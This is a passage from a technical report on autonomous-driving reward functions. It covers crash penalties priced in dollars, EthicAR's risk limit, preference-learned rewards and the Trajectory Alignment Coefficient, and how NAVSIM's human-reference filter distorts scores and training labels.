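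### What a published penalty amounts to in dollars

Comparing these costs with a reward function also requires a value for the driving itself. Suppose a mile is worth $1 to everyone involved, before crash costs. Driving is then better than parking until crashes cost $1 per mile, or about 3.6 times the human crash rate if the mix of severities stays the same. This threshold is far stricter than that of any of the nine reward functions in the survey, and well below the factor of 37 for drunk driving.

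CIRL's speed reward adds up to 36,000 points per kilometre at any speed, or about 58,000 per mile. The 100-point penalty for hitting a pedestrian therefore equals the reward for 2.8 metres of driving. If a mile is worth $1, the penalty is worth about a sixth of a cent, and the current value of a statistical life is some 8 billion times larger. The crash also ends the trip, but the reward this forfeits is worth only about a dollar per remaining mile. Even at $1,000 per mile, the penalty would be worth only $1.73.

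The value of a trip is harder to estimate than the cost of a crash. Knox and colleagues point out that if reward increases linearly with progress, a service that always drops its passengers halfway scores as well as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. They would much prefer the second for their own commutes. The value of reaching a pharmacy depends on whether the passenger needs urgent medicine or a snack, which the car is unlikely to know.

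### A design with a separate limit on risk

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) penalizes a collision according to what the car hits. Its system, EthicAR, gains 25 points for arriving and loses 10 for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road.

Taken alone, these numbers look poorly chosen. At a desired speed of 50 km/h, the car earns about 8.4 points per second if the reward is counted once every tenth of a second: 7 for matching the desired speed and 1.4 for progress. The penalty for hitting a pedestrian is smaller than the reward for two seconds of driving, so it amounts to about 1.5 cents if driving is valued at $1 per mile. The penalties also don't depend on speed, and the penalty for leaving the road is the same as for hitting a pedestrian.

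The ratio of 15 to 10 is also hard to defend as a measure of harm. NHTSA counted 7,080 pedestrians killed and about 71,600 injured in 2024, so 9 percent of pedestrian casualties were deaths, compared with 1.2 percent among people in cars and light trucks. Applying the costs above gives roughly $1.4 million per pedestrian casualty, about ten times NCDOT's figure of $141,000 for an average crash. Counting unreported bumps would lower both averages, but probably wouldn't bring their ratio down to 1.5.

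But EthicAR does not rely on these penalties for most of its caution. Li and Okhrin add a separate cost for risk and train the policy to maximise its return while keeping the expected total of that cost, D, below a limit η. The training objective is

return − λ (D − η)

and the algorithm raises λ while the policy exceeds the limit. In effect, training searches for a price of risk high enough to enforce the limit.

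Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. Harm depends on how abruptly the collision changes each party's speed, which depends on their masses. With Li and Okhrin's coefficients for a side impact, a 1,500 kg car hitting a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h gives a harm score of 0.13 for the pedestrian and 0.02 for the car's occupant. At 20 km/h, the pedestrian's score falls to 0.04. A penalty based on this risk therefore varies with speed and victim, unlike the fixed penalties.

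The cost function gives equal weight to the average risk across all road users, the differences between their risks, and the worst possible harm regardless of its probability. Pedestrians get no extra weight. A "selfish" version counts only the risk to the car.

Li and Okhrin trained the system in simulation on 1,300 recorded traffic scenes and tested it on 75 others. These are the average risks under the strictest limit they tried, with comparison systems that have no limit:

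| Training objective | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Reward minus the risk cost as an ordinary penalty | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| EthicAR, selfish limit | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| EthicAR, limit covering everyone | 0.071 | 0.029 |

Li and Okhrin describe four scenes in detail. In two of them, the policy trained on the reward alone hit a turning car and EthicAR did not. The limit needs suitable training to work. Risky moments are rare, so Li and Okhrin had the algorithm revisit them more often. Without these extra revisits, the average risk to others was 0.165.

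An audit that looked only at the +25, −10 and −15 would therefore misjudge the system, even if it described the reward function correctly. It would also have to examine the limit, and a limit of 0.6 on this scale doesn't correspond to any human crash rate. An auditor should ask for the final value of λ, which would be the closest thing to a weight on risk relative to reward. The evidence is also narrower than it looks in the table, because Li and Okhrin score the policies on the same kind of risk estimate that EthicAR learned to reduce, and 75 scenes are far too few to measure a rate of injuries or deaths.

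### Objections to pricing harm

Many people find it offensive to put a price on a life. The usual reply is that the figure is a price for small changes in risk, spread over many people, before anyone knows who would die. *Crash costs*, an online guide for road engineers and analysts, says the cost of a fatal crash is not meant to declare the value of human life. Any reward function that adds progress and collisions together already contains a price, even if its designers refuse to name one. In CIRL it was a sixth of a cent, and nobody had to justify it. The usual reply holds only for small risks, though. A car facing an even chance of killing someone should not go ahead even if the trip is worth more than $7.1 million, so a financial utility function would need a hard limit when the risk is that high.

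A total in dollars also doesn't show who bears the risk. A benefit of $14.20 to each of a million passengers offsets one death valued at $14.2 million, even if the person who dies is always a pedestrian. This matters in practice because people outside a car or truck accounted for 38 percent of US road deaths in 2024, up from 20 percent in 1996.

Li and Okhrin's term for unequal risk is one answer, but it can lower the total cost when a policy makes one person worse off and nobody better off. If the policy raises only the safest person's risk, the average risk rises, but the term for unequal risk falls by twice as much, so with equal weights the total cost falls. This does not appear to have happened in their results, where the risks to the car and to others both fell. A cap on each person's risk would avoid the problem.

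Consent is a harder problem. Unlike passengers, who choose to get into the car, pedestrians have agreed to nothing, and they are never paid the money counted in the reward function. Pedestrians don't consent individually to human drivers either, and governments use the same values to decide which roads to make safer. These points are a fair defence of a public agency, which answers to the people at risk, but a weaker defence of a company that profits from each mile and chooses its own penalties, unless a regulator sets the values or at least sees them.

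Valuations based on willingness to pay also rise with income. The World Bank's *The Value of a Statistical Life in the Context of Road Safety* (2025) gives formulas for countries that lack their own estimates. With Y as national income per person in dollars, the value in millions of dollars is 0.404 × (Y/5,726)^1.2 for low- and middle-income countries and 3.206 × (Y/42,087)^0.8 for high-income ones. The value is about $114,000 at an income of $2,000 and $5.4 million at $80,000. A ministry with a small budget may need the local value to choose between road projects. But if a reward function used these values, it would be worthwhile for a car to take 47 times as much risk with a pedestrian's life in the poorer country to save the same amount of money. A developer can avoid this by using a single value everywhere, much as the US Department of Transportation publishes one national figure for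 all income groups.

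## Testing reward functions learned from human judgments

Instead of setting a weight for every outcome by hand, a designer can ask people to compare drives, or record how people drive, and have an algorithm learn the weights. The learned reward function still implies an acceptable crash rate, but nobody has chosen that rate, and the usual tests of learned reward functions can't show whether it is sensible.

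### Learning from comparisons

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, describe the standard recipe, which dates from 2017. People mark the better of two trajectories, which are recordings of a trip or part of one. The researchers decide what form the reward function takes, such as a weighted sum of progress, speed and collisions, or a neural network. To connect rewards with choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

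P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(G(A) − G(B))))

G(A) and G(B) are the returns of the two trajectories. If the returns are equal, the model predicts that people choose each trajectory half the time. It predicts that they choose A 73 percent of the time if A's return is 1 point higher, and 99.3 percent of the time if A's return is 5 points higher.

The algorithm starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them to make the choices people made as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log P over those choices. If the model gave a choice a probability of 73 percent, that choice has a loss of 0.31. The opposite choice would have a loss of 1.31 and would change the weights more. Once the weights converge, the researchers train a policy on the learned reward function as they would on a handwritten one.

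### Learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from people's recorded actions. It needs a model of how a driver chooses actions given a reward function, and it searches for the reward function that makes the recorded actions most probable under that model. A common choice is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βA). Here A is the action's expected return minus that of the best action, so it is zero for the best action and negative for the rest, and β sets how reliably the driver picks good actions.

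*Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (2021) applies inverse reinforcement learning to recordings of real drivers in forced merges. The learned reward weights depend on the assumed driver model. In the paper's own model, drivers with right of way tend to leave responsibility for safety to the other driver, but the weights for both cars tend to favour safety and comfort if a rival model that treats both drivers alike is used instead.

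### Why the result is hard to check

Nobody knows the true reward function of a merging driver, so the researchers could not compare it with the learned one. Instead, they measured how far simulated cars strayed from the recorded paths. That is a reasonable test of a traffic model, but different reward functions can produce the same driving. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions often fit demonstrations or comparisons equally well, even with unlimited data. This ambiguity is harmless if they all lead to the same policy, but they may not.

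*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that two reward functions differing only by a constant can predict identical choices and still have different best policies. LeTS-Drive, the crowd-driving system, can illustrate this. Its car loses 0.1 points every tenth of a second. Adding 0.1 points to every step raises the returns of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted choices between them stay the same. Whole trips differ in length, however, so the parked car's return rises from −120 to 0, while the successful car's rises only from −31.4 to −1.8. The best policy for a safe enough car therefore changes from driving to staying parked.

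Knox and colleagues suggest that their sanity checks, including the indifference point, could at least partly evaluate a learned objective. Researchers more often use a rank correlation for this.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) to measure how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences. A person compares pairs of trajectories, the reward function ranks the same pairs by return, and the coefficient is Kendall's tau-b, a standard rank correlation:

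TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y is the number that tie only for the person. A score of 1 means full agreement, and −1 means complete reversal. This measure requires only the person's choices, while several earlier ones require the true reward function.

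Their driving example gives an arrival 10 points, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. It also includes a gamble in which the car arrives nine times in ten and otherwise crashes, for an expected return of 4. The reward function therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, but most people would surely rank it below. If they agree with the reward function on the other five of the six pairs, the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Without the gamble, it would be 1.

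The coefficient seems to help people who write reward functions by hand. In the 2026 study, 11 practitioners tuned the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft game, to match one expert's preferences. Six of them saw the coefficient after each change and five did not. Policies trained on their final weights landed on the target pad 63 percent of the time when the practitioners had seen the coefficient and 20 percent when they had not. Policies trained on the game's own reward function landed there 100 percent of the time. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the groups were so small.

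### Learning from imagined trajectories

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, September 2026) uses the coefficient to grade learned objectives in settings where the correct objective is known. Its method, EARS, is designed to learn from comparisons without running a policy, since collecting bad trajectories in the real world can be expensive or dangerous. First, two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and write a small set of measurable features as code, each with a plausible range. The algorithm then makes up trajectories by drawing a random total for each feature. It picks pairs whose ranking is still uncertain, asks which trajectory is preferred, and fits the feature weights to the answers. The two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features, which should make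 them easier to compare.

The three domains are lockdown rules in a pandemic, insulin doses for a diabetes patient, and a fleet of automated vehicles on a highway. Each has two target reward functions from a 2022 study of misspecified rewards by Pan and colleagues. In the main baselines, a language model writes the reward function directly, given either no description of the goals, a realistic description, or a very detailed one based on the target's code. For each target, the researchers took 500 trajectories from different points in training a policy on that target. They then computed the correlation coefficient between the target's ranking of the trajectories and the learned function's ranking.

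In the most practical version, a language model reads a description of the goals and labels the imagined pairs, so no person has to compare anything. With the realistic descriptions, the average coefficients over three runs were:

| Target reward function | Language model writes it directly | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin, minimise health risks | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Insulin, minimise cost and deaths | 0.79 | 0.89 |
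| Lockdowns, without a penalty for needless tightening | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Highway, speed with safe gaps and smooth driving | 0.27 | about 0 |
| Highway, speed only | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The lockdown target that penalises needless tightening was hard for both methods, and EARS reached only 0.32 even with the detailed description. On the highway target that includes safety, the detailed description raised EARS to 0.20, with a standard error of 0.20.

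The researchers also let the target reward function label the pairs. EARS then scored 0.90 on the speed-only highway target and between 0.71 and 0.94 on the insulin and lockdown targets, using 2,000 noisy labels. It needed far fewer labels than a standard method that learns from real trajectories. These scores are probably too high, because the labels came from a stand-in labeller fitted to the ranking of the same 500 test trajectories. The researchers used the stand-in because the targets cannot be applied to imagined trajectories. The experiments with written descriptions don't have this problem. Neither set of experiments used human labels, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can sensibly judge trajectories that may be physically impossible.

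For highway driving, even a high coefficient would prove little, because neither target reward function handles collisions well. The target with safe gaps gives up to 1 point per step for matching the desired speed, and 0 for a step with a collision or with all traffic standing still. A fleet that drives well for a while and then crashes therefore outscores one that never moves, the same fault that Knox and colleagues found in seven of nine published reward functions. The other target is the average speed, with no collision term. Given the detailed description, the language model reproduced this target's ranking perfectly, with a coefficient of 1.00.

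The written description may also explain part of the poor result on the safer target, though the study does not test this. The description calls safety "the absolute baseline" and gives any attempt with a collision a score of zero, whereas the formula zeroes only the step with the collision. A language model that follows the description should therefore rank crashes lower than the target does, which would count as an error in the coefficient.

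### What a ranking leaves out

Even a sensible target has a property that no ranking of single trajectories can recover. The following comparison is a derivation from Knox and colleagues' indifference formula, applied to two invented reward functions with trips of 10 km:

| | Lenient function | Strict function |
|---|---|---|
| Return for a crash | −10 | −100,000 |
| Return for staying parked | 0 | 0 |
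| Return for arriving | 1 | 1 |
| Successful trips per crash at the indifference point | 10 | 100,000 |
| Km per collision at the indifference point | 105 | 1 million |

Both functions rank arriving first and crashing last, so each gets a coefficient of 1 against anyone who agrees with that order. Comparing them with human crash rates shows a difference that the coefficient misses. The lenient function scores driving above parking even for a car that crashes every 110 km, about 7,000 times the US rate of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km. The strict function scores driving and parking equally at a crash rate slightly below the average US driver's.

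In the insulin experiments, for example, the cost-based target deducts 10 trillion points if the patient dies. If each dose stays within the allowed range of 0 to 1, the deductions for insulin and low blood sugar total at most about 2,600 points over the 5,760 steps. Deducting only 2,600 points for death, almost 4 billion times less, would therefore leave every pair of trajectories in the same order, and the coefficient would still be 0.89.

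The Bradley-Terry model can in principle recover the size of a difference in reward from how often people choose the worse option. Skalse and colleagues distinguish error-free comparisons, which reveal only an order, from comparisons with this kind of random error, which also reveal magnitudes. This doesn't help much with crashes, because a gap of 10 points implies that people choose the crash over the parked car only once in 22,000 comparisons, and a gap of 100,000 that they never do.

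The fitted gaps may also be badly wrong. Suppose people choose arriving over parking 999 times in 1,000, and parking over crashing equally often. The model assigns both gaps 6.9 points, so it rates parking and driving equally when driving produces one crash per successful trip. Whitfill and Slocum make the same objection for language models in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025). Nearly everyone prefers a text without a spelling error, and nearly everyone prefers one without dangerous medical advice, so a model fitted to these choices treats the two improvements as equally important. They also prove that no algorithm can always find the most preferred language model from such comparisons alone.

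The penalty then depends on technical choices, as the 2026 study of the coefficient shows. Besides Lunar Lander, the study covers the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the researchers used 118 comparisons to teach aggressive and timid driving styles. For timid driving, the Bradley-Terry fit gave a collision penalty of 0.8, while a smoothed version of the coefficient gave 2.4 from the same comparisons. Both fits set the reward for overtaking to zero. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in the limit, every reward function that orders all the pairs correctly gets the same score on their smoothed measure, so one cannot tell from the comparisons which penalty is right. For aggressive driving, which the researchers defined partly by more collisions, both fits gave a penalty close to zero.

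### Rare crashes and questions about gambles

Ordinary driving data also contain hardly any crashes to compare. A ten-second clip at 50 km/h covers 139 metres, so at one crash per 800,000 km, a random collection would need nearly 6 million clips to include one. Demonstrations by careful drivers likewise show how much room the drivers leave, but almost never what they would give up to avoid a collision.

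Researchers can create crashes in a simulator or invent them, as EARS does, but the reward function still needs a way to represent them. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes a driving reward with five features: distance from the road edge, speed, distance from the lane centre, alignment with the road and closeness to other cars. It has no separate term for a crash, so hitting a car counts only as being very close to it. More crash clips would not establish how much worse a crash is than other outcomes, because even if a thousand people all prefer a parked car to a crashed one, their answers show only which is worse.

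One question about a gamble can separate the lenient function from the strict one, which no comparison of single trajectories can do. Given a choice between staying parked and taking a trip with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a crash, most people would presumably stay parked. The lenient function gives that trip an expected return of 0.99, and the strict one gives it −99. If the answers are consistent, four well-chosen questions could narrow the acceptable risk from anywhere between 1 in 10 and 1 in a million to within a factor of about two.

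The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient can already handle such questions, because Muslimani and colleagues defined it over probability distributions of trajectories. But they use their driving gamble only as an illustration, and the preferences in the Lunar Lander study are about single clips. People may also find it hard to tell a risk of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in a million, and they may answer differently as passengers than as pedestrians.

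Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to replace a worse chatbot answer with a better one, rather than which answer they preferred. They collected prices for more than 25,000 pairs, and pricing a pair took 6 to 10 percent longer than choosing between the answers. On pairs held back for testing, a model trained on the prices predicted the stated prices with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained on choices. This test favours the model trained on prices, and nobody had to pay what they stated. Still, the prices carried information that the choices lacked. Asking what people would pay to prevent crashes would again involve the value of a statistical life.

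Designers could use human crash records to avoid asking people to judge tiny probabilities. They could learn everyday trade-offs, such as comfort against delay, from people's comparisons, then choose a human crash rate and solve the indifference formula for the crash penalty, as for LeTS-Drive. Nobody appears to have tested this combination, and designers would still have to defend the rate they chose.

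### Auditing predicted rewards for robots

A robot's learned objective can also fail because it scores a predicted event instead of an actual one. In *Trusting Imagined Futures* (November 2026), a video model generates a clip of what a robot arm would do, and a reward model predicts the behaviour's utility from that clip. The researchers paired 32,000 clips with simulated executions of the same actions, which let them compare each predicted utility with a reference utility calculated from progress, correctness of the goal, quality of handling, stability and safety.

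Under the paper's cut-offs, a behaviour is a high-scoring failure if its actual utility is low and its predicted utility is far higher. A second, much smaller network, the auditor, learns to detect these failures from the reward model's scores, their uncertainty and the quality of the clip, without access to the execution.

In the test, the reward model scored a new behaviour above the existing training example in 310 cases, and 23 of these were high-scoring failures. When one failure and one of the other cases were picked at random, the auditor gave the failure the higher risk score 77 percent of the time. The fifth of cases with the highest risk scores contained 14 failures, and the fifth with the lowest contained 1. The risk scores are useful for sorting cases, but an engineer who discarded only the riskiest fifth would still keep 9 of the 23 failures.

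The researchers then used the auditor to help choose which recorded behaviours a policy should imitate. Average success on 40 simulated tasks rose from 73.25 percent with the existing examples to 76.25 percent, and the audit step accounted for 1.47 points of the gain. For a real robot arm, they chose from 60 sets of five recorded attempts. Using the auditor raised the number of chosen attempts that completed the task from 45 to 47, and the number that did so without a collision or other mishap from 35 to 42. In one example, the auditor rejected an attempt that pushed a block over the line but hit an obstacle on the way.

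The reference utility itself deserves the crash-against-parked test. It is

(0.35 × progress + 0.30 × goal + 0.20 × handling + 0.15 × stability) × (0.35 + 0.65 × safety)

with each score between 0 and 1 and a cap of 0.339 when safety is low. A robot that finishes its task perfectly apart from a safety score of 0 gets 0.339. A robot that stands still, with full marks for stability and safety and none for anything else, gets 0.15. The auditor cannot flag this ordering, because its training treats the reference utility as correct.

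## Excusing a rule violation when the human driver also commits it

NAVSIM, a benchmark for driving policies, also relies on a reference that may be wrong: the path a human driver took in the same scene. *NAVSIM* (2024) describes the first version. The policy, which researchers in this field call a planner, receives sensor data from a real traffic scene and plans a path for the next four seconds. A simulator moves the car along that path and scores it from 0 to 1, which most papers multiply by 100:

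score = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. The other terms measure progress (EP), the time margin before a possible collision (TTC) and comfort (C).

Much recorded driving is so simple that a car holding its speed and heading scored 79, against 91 for the human drivers. The designers therefore aimed to drop scenes where this method scored above 80, and scenes where the human scored below 80, partly because such a low human score often points to a labelling error. On the remaining scenes, the method scored 22 and the humans 95.

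Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced a second version with more rules:

score = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

DDC covers driving against traffic, TLC red lights and LK lane keeping. HC checks whether the plan continues smoothly from the car's recent motion, and EC whether consecutive plans agree with each other. This version also has a human-reference filter, which changes each subscore m except EC before the formula combines them:

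filter(m) = 1 if the human scored 0 on m; otherwise the planner's own score on m

Suppose a planner gets full marks except that it crosses a red light. It scores 0, but it scores 1 if the recorded human also crossed on red. If the only violation is in lane keeping and the human also committed it, the filter raises the score from 0.875 to 1.

### What a human failure can mean

Cao and colleagues wanted to avoid penalising planners for sensible driving or for errors in the data. In their supplementary material, Cao and colleagues show a scene where a truck hides a green light and the dataset records it as red. In another, the driver makes a safe, narrow turn past a stationary car and fails the time-to-collision rule. There are at least four reasons why a human might score zero, and they call for different responses:

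| Reason for the human's zero | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is too crude | A safe turn close to a stationary car | Change the rule |
| The map or a label is wrong | A green light recorded as red | Correct the label |
| The manoeuvre was justified | Crossing into the opposite lane to pass an obstacle | Excuse similar paths |
| The human drove badly | Drifting between two lanes | Keep the penalty |

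The filter uses only the human's zero, so it gives full marks in all four cases. It also doesn't check whether the planner's violation resembles the human's. If the human moved a metre to the left to pass a van, a planner that wanders across the road also gets full marks for lane keeping. And if the human really ran a red light, a planner that stops can score lower than one that drives through, because stopping may reduce its progress.

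The filter excuses a violation only when the human scores exactly zero on the rule, so the driving-direction rule can penalise the planner for a small violation but not for a larger one. That rule gives half marks for covering 2 to 6 metres against traffic within a second, and zero for 6 metres or more. If the human and the planner both cover 5 metres, the planner loses half its score, but if both cover 7 metres, it loses nothing.

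Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter could hide important failures, since human driving "is not always a gold standard for safety". Having no filter also causes problems. Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* describes a benchmark for simulated traffic in which labelling errors create false collisions that count towards the score.

### When the simulator fails for everyone

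A human can also score zero because the simulator malfunctions. In *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a deliberately bad planner that drives straight ahead without information about other traffic. On 12,146 test scenes it scored 79.6, while a replay of the human drivers' paths scored 74.0. A second planner, which followed the route but also ignored traffic, scored 79.2.

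They traced the result to the step in which NAVSIM calculates the car's speed from the planned positions. This calculation was unstable on their machine with the software versions specified in the public instructions. In one example it gave a starting speed of −491 metres per second instead of about 12.5. Simulated cars ended up kilometres from the road. The human's path went through the same calculation, so the human failed the road and lane rules in almost every scene, and the filter then excused every planner from those rules.

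| Planner | Fault present, filter on | Fault present, filter off | Fault bypassed, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead, ignores traffic | 79.6 | 0.00 | 13.3 |
| Human replay | 74.0 | 0.00 | 88.9 |
| PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner | 67.1 | 0.09 | 86.2 |

The filter made the fault much harder to notice, though it did not cause it. A human score of zero would have alerted anyone running the benchmark, but the filter made the scores look plausible. The collision rules still mostly applied, because a car that flies off the map rarely hits anyone and so the human rarely failed them.

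Wei and colleagues do not know how many published results the fault affected, because researchers rarely list the numerical libraries they use. They recommend that researchers list these libraries, report how often the filter turns a failure into a pass, and, as a check, include planners that ignore traffic.

### From scores to training labels

Many recent planners learn from the benchmark's own scoring rules. Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CLOVER* that a path close to the recorded one can still cause a collision, and that a path far from it may be good. Imitating the human therefore isn't enough, so researchers train a network to predict how the benchmark would score each path. This network is a learned objective, and it can reproduce any mistake in the scoring rules.

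Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, measured how this exemption changes the training labels for GTRS-Dense, a scorer from *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (2025). Each scene in the training data has 16,384 candidate paths, and each path has a label for every rule. If the human driver scored zero on a rule, the labeling program marks all 16,384 paths as passing it. Guo and colleagues reran the program without this step and compared the two sets of labels.

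The human driver scored zero on at least one rule in 12,576 of the 103,288 training scenes. In 11,237 scenes, or 10.9 percent of the total, some paths passed a rule and others failed it, but the filter changed the published labels to show them all passing, which removed a difference that training would otherwise have used. The simulator fault does not explain these cases, because every simulated human path in them stayed within 5.53 metres of the recorded one.

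Most of the excused failures concern lane keeping. A car fails this rule if its centre stays more than half a metre from the middle of the lane for over two seconds outside an intersection. The human failed it in 9,982 scenes. In the median such scene, 14,391 of the 16,384 candidate paths had also failed before the filter marked them as passing. Across all scenes and rules, the filter changed 1.4 percent of the labels, but these changes are concentrated in scenes where most paths were bad.

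Few of the excused paths resemble the human's path. The median excused path strayed as far as 6.09 metres from the middle of the lane, compared with 1.43 metres for the human. Only 9.1 percent stayed within half a metre of the human's path throughout. About two thirds of all excused paths also left the drivable area, but the labels still penalise that separately, so the filter does not make such a path look good overall.

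### What the released model learned

To see whether the changed labels mattered, Guo and colleagues tested how well the released model separates paths that keep the lane from paths that don't. They measured this with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model scores a random path that keeps the lane higher than a random path from the same scene that doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

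The median AUC was 0.71 on test scenes where the human had failed lane keeping and 0.98 on other scenes with a similar number of failing paths. Hydra-MDP, a second model trained on the same labels, scored 0.66 and 0.98.

Even if scenes where a human leaves the lane are harder to judge, that alone can't explain the gap. Guo and colleagues checked the model's predictions for the drivable-area rule, whose labels the filter never changed. Those predictions worsened much less on the same scenes.

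They then trained the released model for another 300 steps in three ways: with the published labels, with the excused labels left out, and with the original failures restored. They ran each version three times. Restoring the failures raised the AUC on the forgiven test scenes, meaning those where the human failed at least one of five rules, from between 0.71 and 0.72 to between 0.82 and 0.84. It also changed how the planner drove. The table gives the range over the three runs, in points out of 100, relative to training on the published labels. Guo and colleagues turned the filter off for this comparison.

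| Subscore | 1,816 forgiven scenes | 10,330 other scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | +2.5 to +3.5 | +0.3 to +0.7 |
| Agreement between consecutive plans | −7.6 to −6.3 | −2.1 to −0.8 |
| Overall score | −0.24 to +0.42 | −0.26 to +0.05 |

The planner kept its lane better but changed its plan more from one moment to the next, which can make the ride jerky. The cause is unclear, and plans became less consistent even in scenes where the lane-keeping result stayed the same. The overall score did not change measurably. Lane keeping has a weight of only 2 in 16, so a gain of 3 points adds less than 0.4 to the total, and the loss of consistency, which has the same weight, lowers the total.

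The overall score barely changes with the lane-keeping labels. In another run, Guo and colleagues marked every path in every scene as keeping its lane. The lane-keeping subscore fell by 1.2 points and the overall score by 0.05, which is within the noise. An unchanged overall score is therefore weak evidence that the filter does no harm.

Teams competing on the benchmark also have little reason to restore the failures. With the filter on, as in normal scoring, the lane-keeping gain on forgiven scenes shrank to between 0.1 and 0.5 points, and the overall score fell slightly in two of the three runs. The filter raises the released model's overall score from 86.6 to 90.0. For comparison, the three best planners listed in *DriveWLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) score 90.1, 90.0 and 89.9, all with the filter on.

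### Abstaining, keeping the penalty or reviewing by hand

Leaving out the excused labels is the most cautious automatic remedy. If a human zero means that the rule may not apply, the training data should arguably omit the label for that rule in that scene instead of marking every path as good. In the experiment, this caused no clear loss of consistency, but it helped little. The AUC on forgiven test scenes was 0.72 to 0.73, hardly higher than with the published labels. The model had already learned from the wrong labels, and removing them gave it nothing to learn in their place. Training from scratch might work better, but Guo and colleagues did not try it.

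Keeping the penalty had a much larger effect, but it brings back the errors the filter was meant to remove. The hidden green light would again count as red, and the model would learn to stop there. In 1,589 training scenes, the restored labels would disqualify all 16,384 candidates under the model's selection formula, leaving no basis for choosing among them.

Of the three remedies, only manual review can distinguish a bad label from bad driving. It looks feasible, since reviewing all 12,576 scenes at one minute each would take about 210 hours. A random sample of 400 would be enough to estimate how common each cause is to within about five percentage points. Sisask and colleagues did something similar when they sorted 110 red-light violations by cause. Nobody appears to have done this for NAVSIM, so we don't know what share of the human failures was actually bad driving.

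Until then, it seems reasonable to treat the rules differently. For traffic lights, abstaining is safer because a wrong label can reverse the correct action. For lane keeping, the scorer could measure each candidate's distance from the human's path instead of the middle of the lane. A path that passes the van as the human did would then be acceptable, but Guo and colleagues calculated that 64 percent of the excused paths would still fail. They used this measure only as a diagnostic, not for training.

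Designers can also fix the rule itself. Autoware Foundation's *EPDMS Metrics* describes a version of the score for Autoware, an open-source driving system, that exempts signalled lane changes and slow queues from the lane-keeping rule. This version still uses the human-reference filter, but the revised rule should produce fewer false alarms for the filter to remove.

### One driver or many

A recording of one driver's path doesn't show how unusual a violation was, since another driver in the same scene might have stayed in the lane. The violation rate across many drivers does show how unusual it was, but not which violations were justified.

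With the filter off, the released GTRS-Dense model fails lane keeping in 14.2 percent of the NAVSIM test scenes. The human drivers failed it in somewhere between 12.3 and 15.0 percent, so the model does roughly as well as they did. With the filter on, the model's failure rate drops to 3.5 percent, which makes it look far better than the human drivers it learned from.

The difference between 14.2 and 3.5 percent also means that the model and the human both failed in about 1,300 scenes, which is most of the scenes where the human failed. Perhaps the road or the rule makes failure hard to avoid there. But the model was trained partly on human demonstrations, so it may have learned the drivers' habits.

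A population rate can also expose errors in individual recordings. In ten of the training scenes, the human driver scores zero for causing a collision. The whole dataset covers 120 hours of driving, or 6,000 km at an average of 50 km/h. Even at the San Francisco ride-hailing rate of one crash per 24,800 km, we would expect only about a quarter of a crash in that distance. Most of the ten are therefore probably labelling or simulation errors, and excusing them is reasonable. The same reasoning doesn't work for lane keeping, because people often leave the middle of the lane and we can't learn from crash records how often they should.

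A single recording also covers only the situation the driver met. The official NAVSIM test adds synthetic scenes in which the car starts from a slightly different position. No human drove these scenes, and *WA-JEPA* (2026) notes that the filter does not apply to them. On the March 2026 leaderboard, the planner DrivoR scored 94.8 for lane keeping in the recorded scenes and 56.0 in the synthetic ones. Cao and colleagues attribute such drops to unfamiliar situations, but the missing filter may explain part of this drop. Scoring the synthetic scenes against human behaviour would require a model of what a competent driver would do in them.

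## Measuring how much, where and when people drive

Calculating the crash rate for a population of human drivers requires knowing how far they drove. Police record individual crashes, but nobody reads every car's odometer, so the distance in the denominator is an estimate. It is usually measured in vehicle miles travelled (VMT). A car adds one vehicle mile for each mile it drives, however many people are inside.

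### Traffic counts, models and phones

Most US mileage figures start with traffic counts. States count passing vehicles at selected points, some all year and others for short periods, and adjust the short counts for season and day of the week. Analysts then multiply the average daily traffic on each stretch of road by its length. If 10,000 vehicles a day use a 2-mile stretch, that makes 20,000 vehicle miles a day, or 7.3 million a year.

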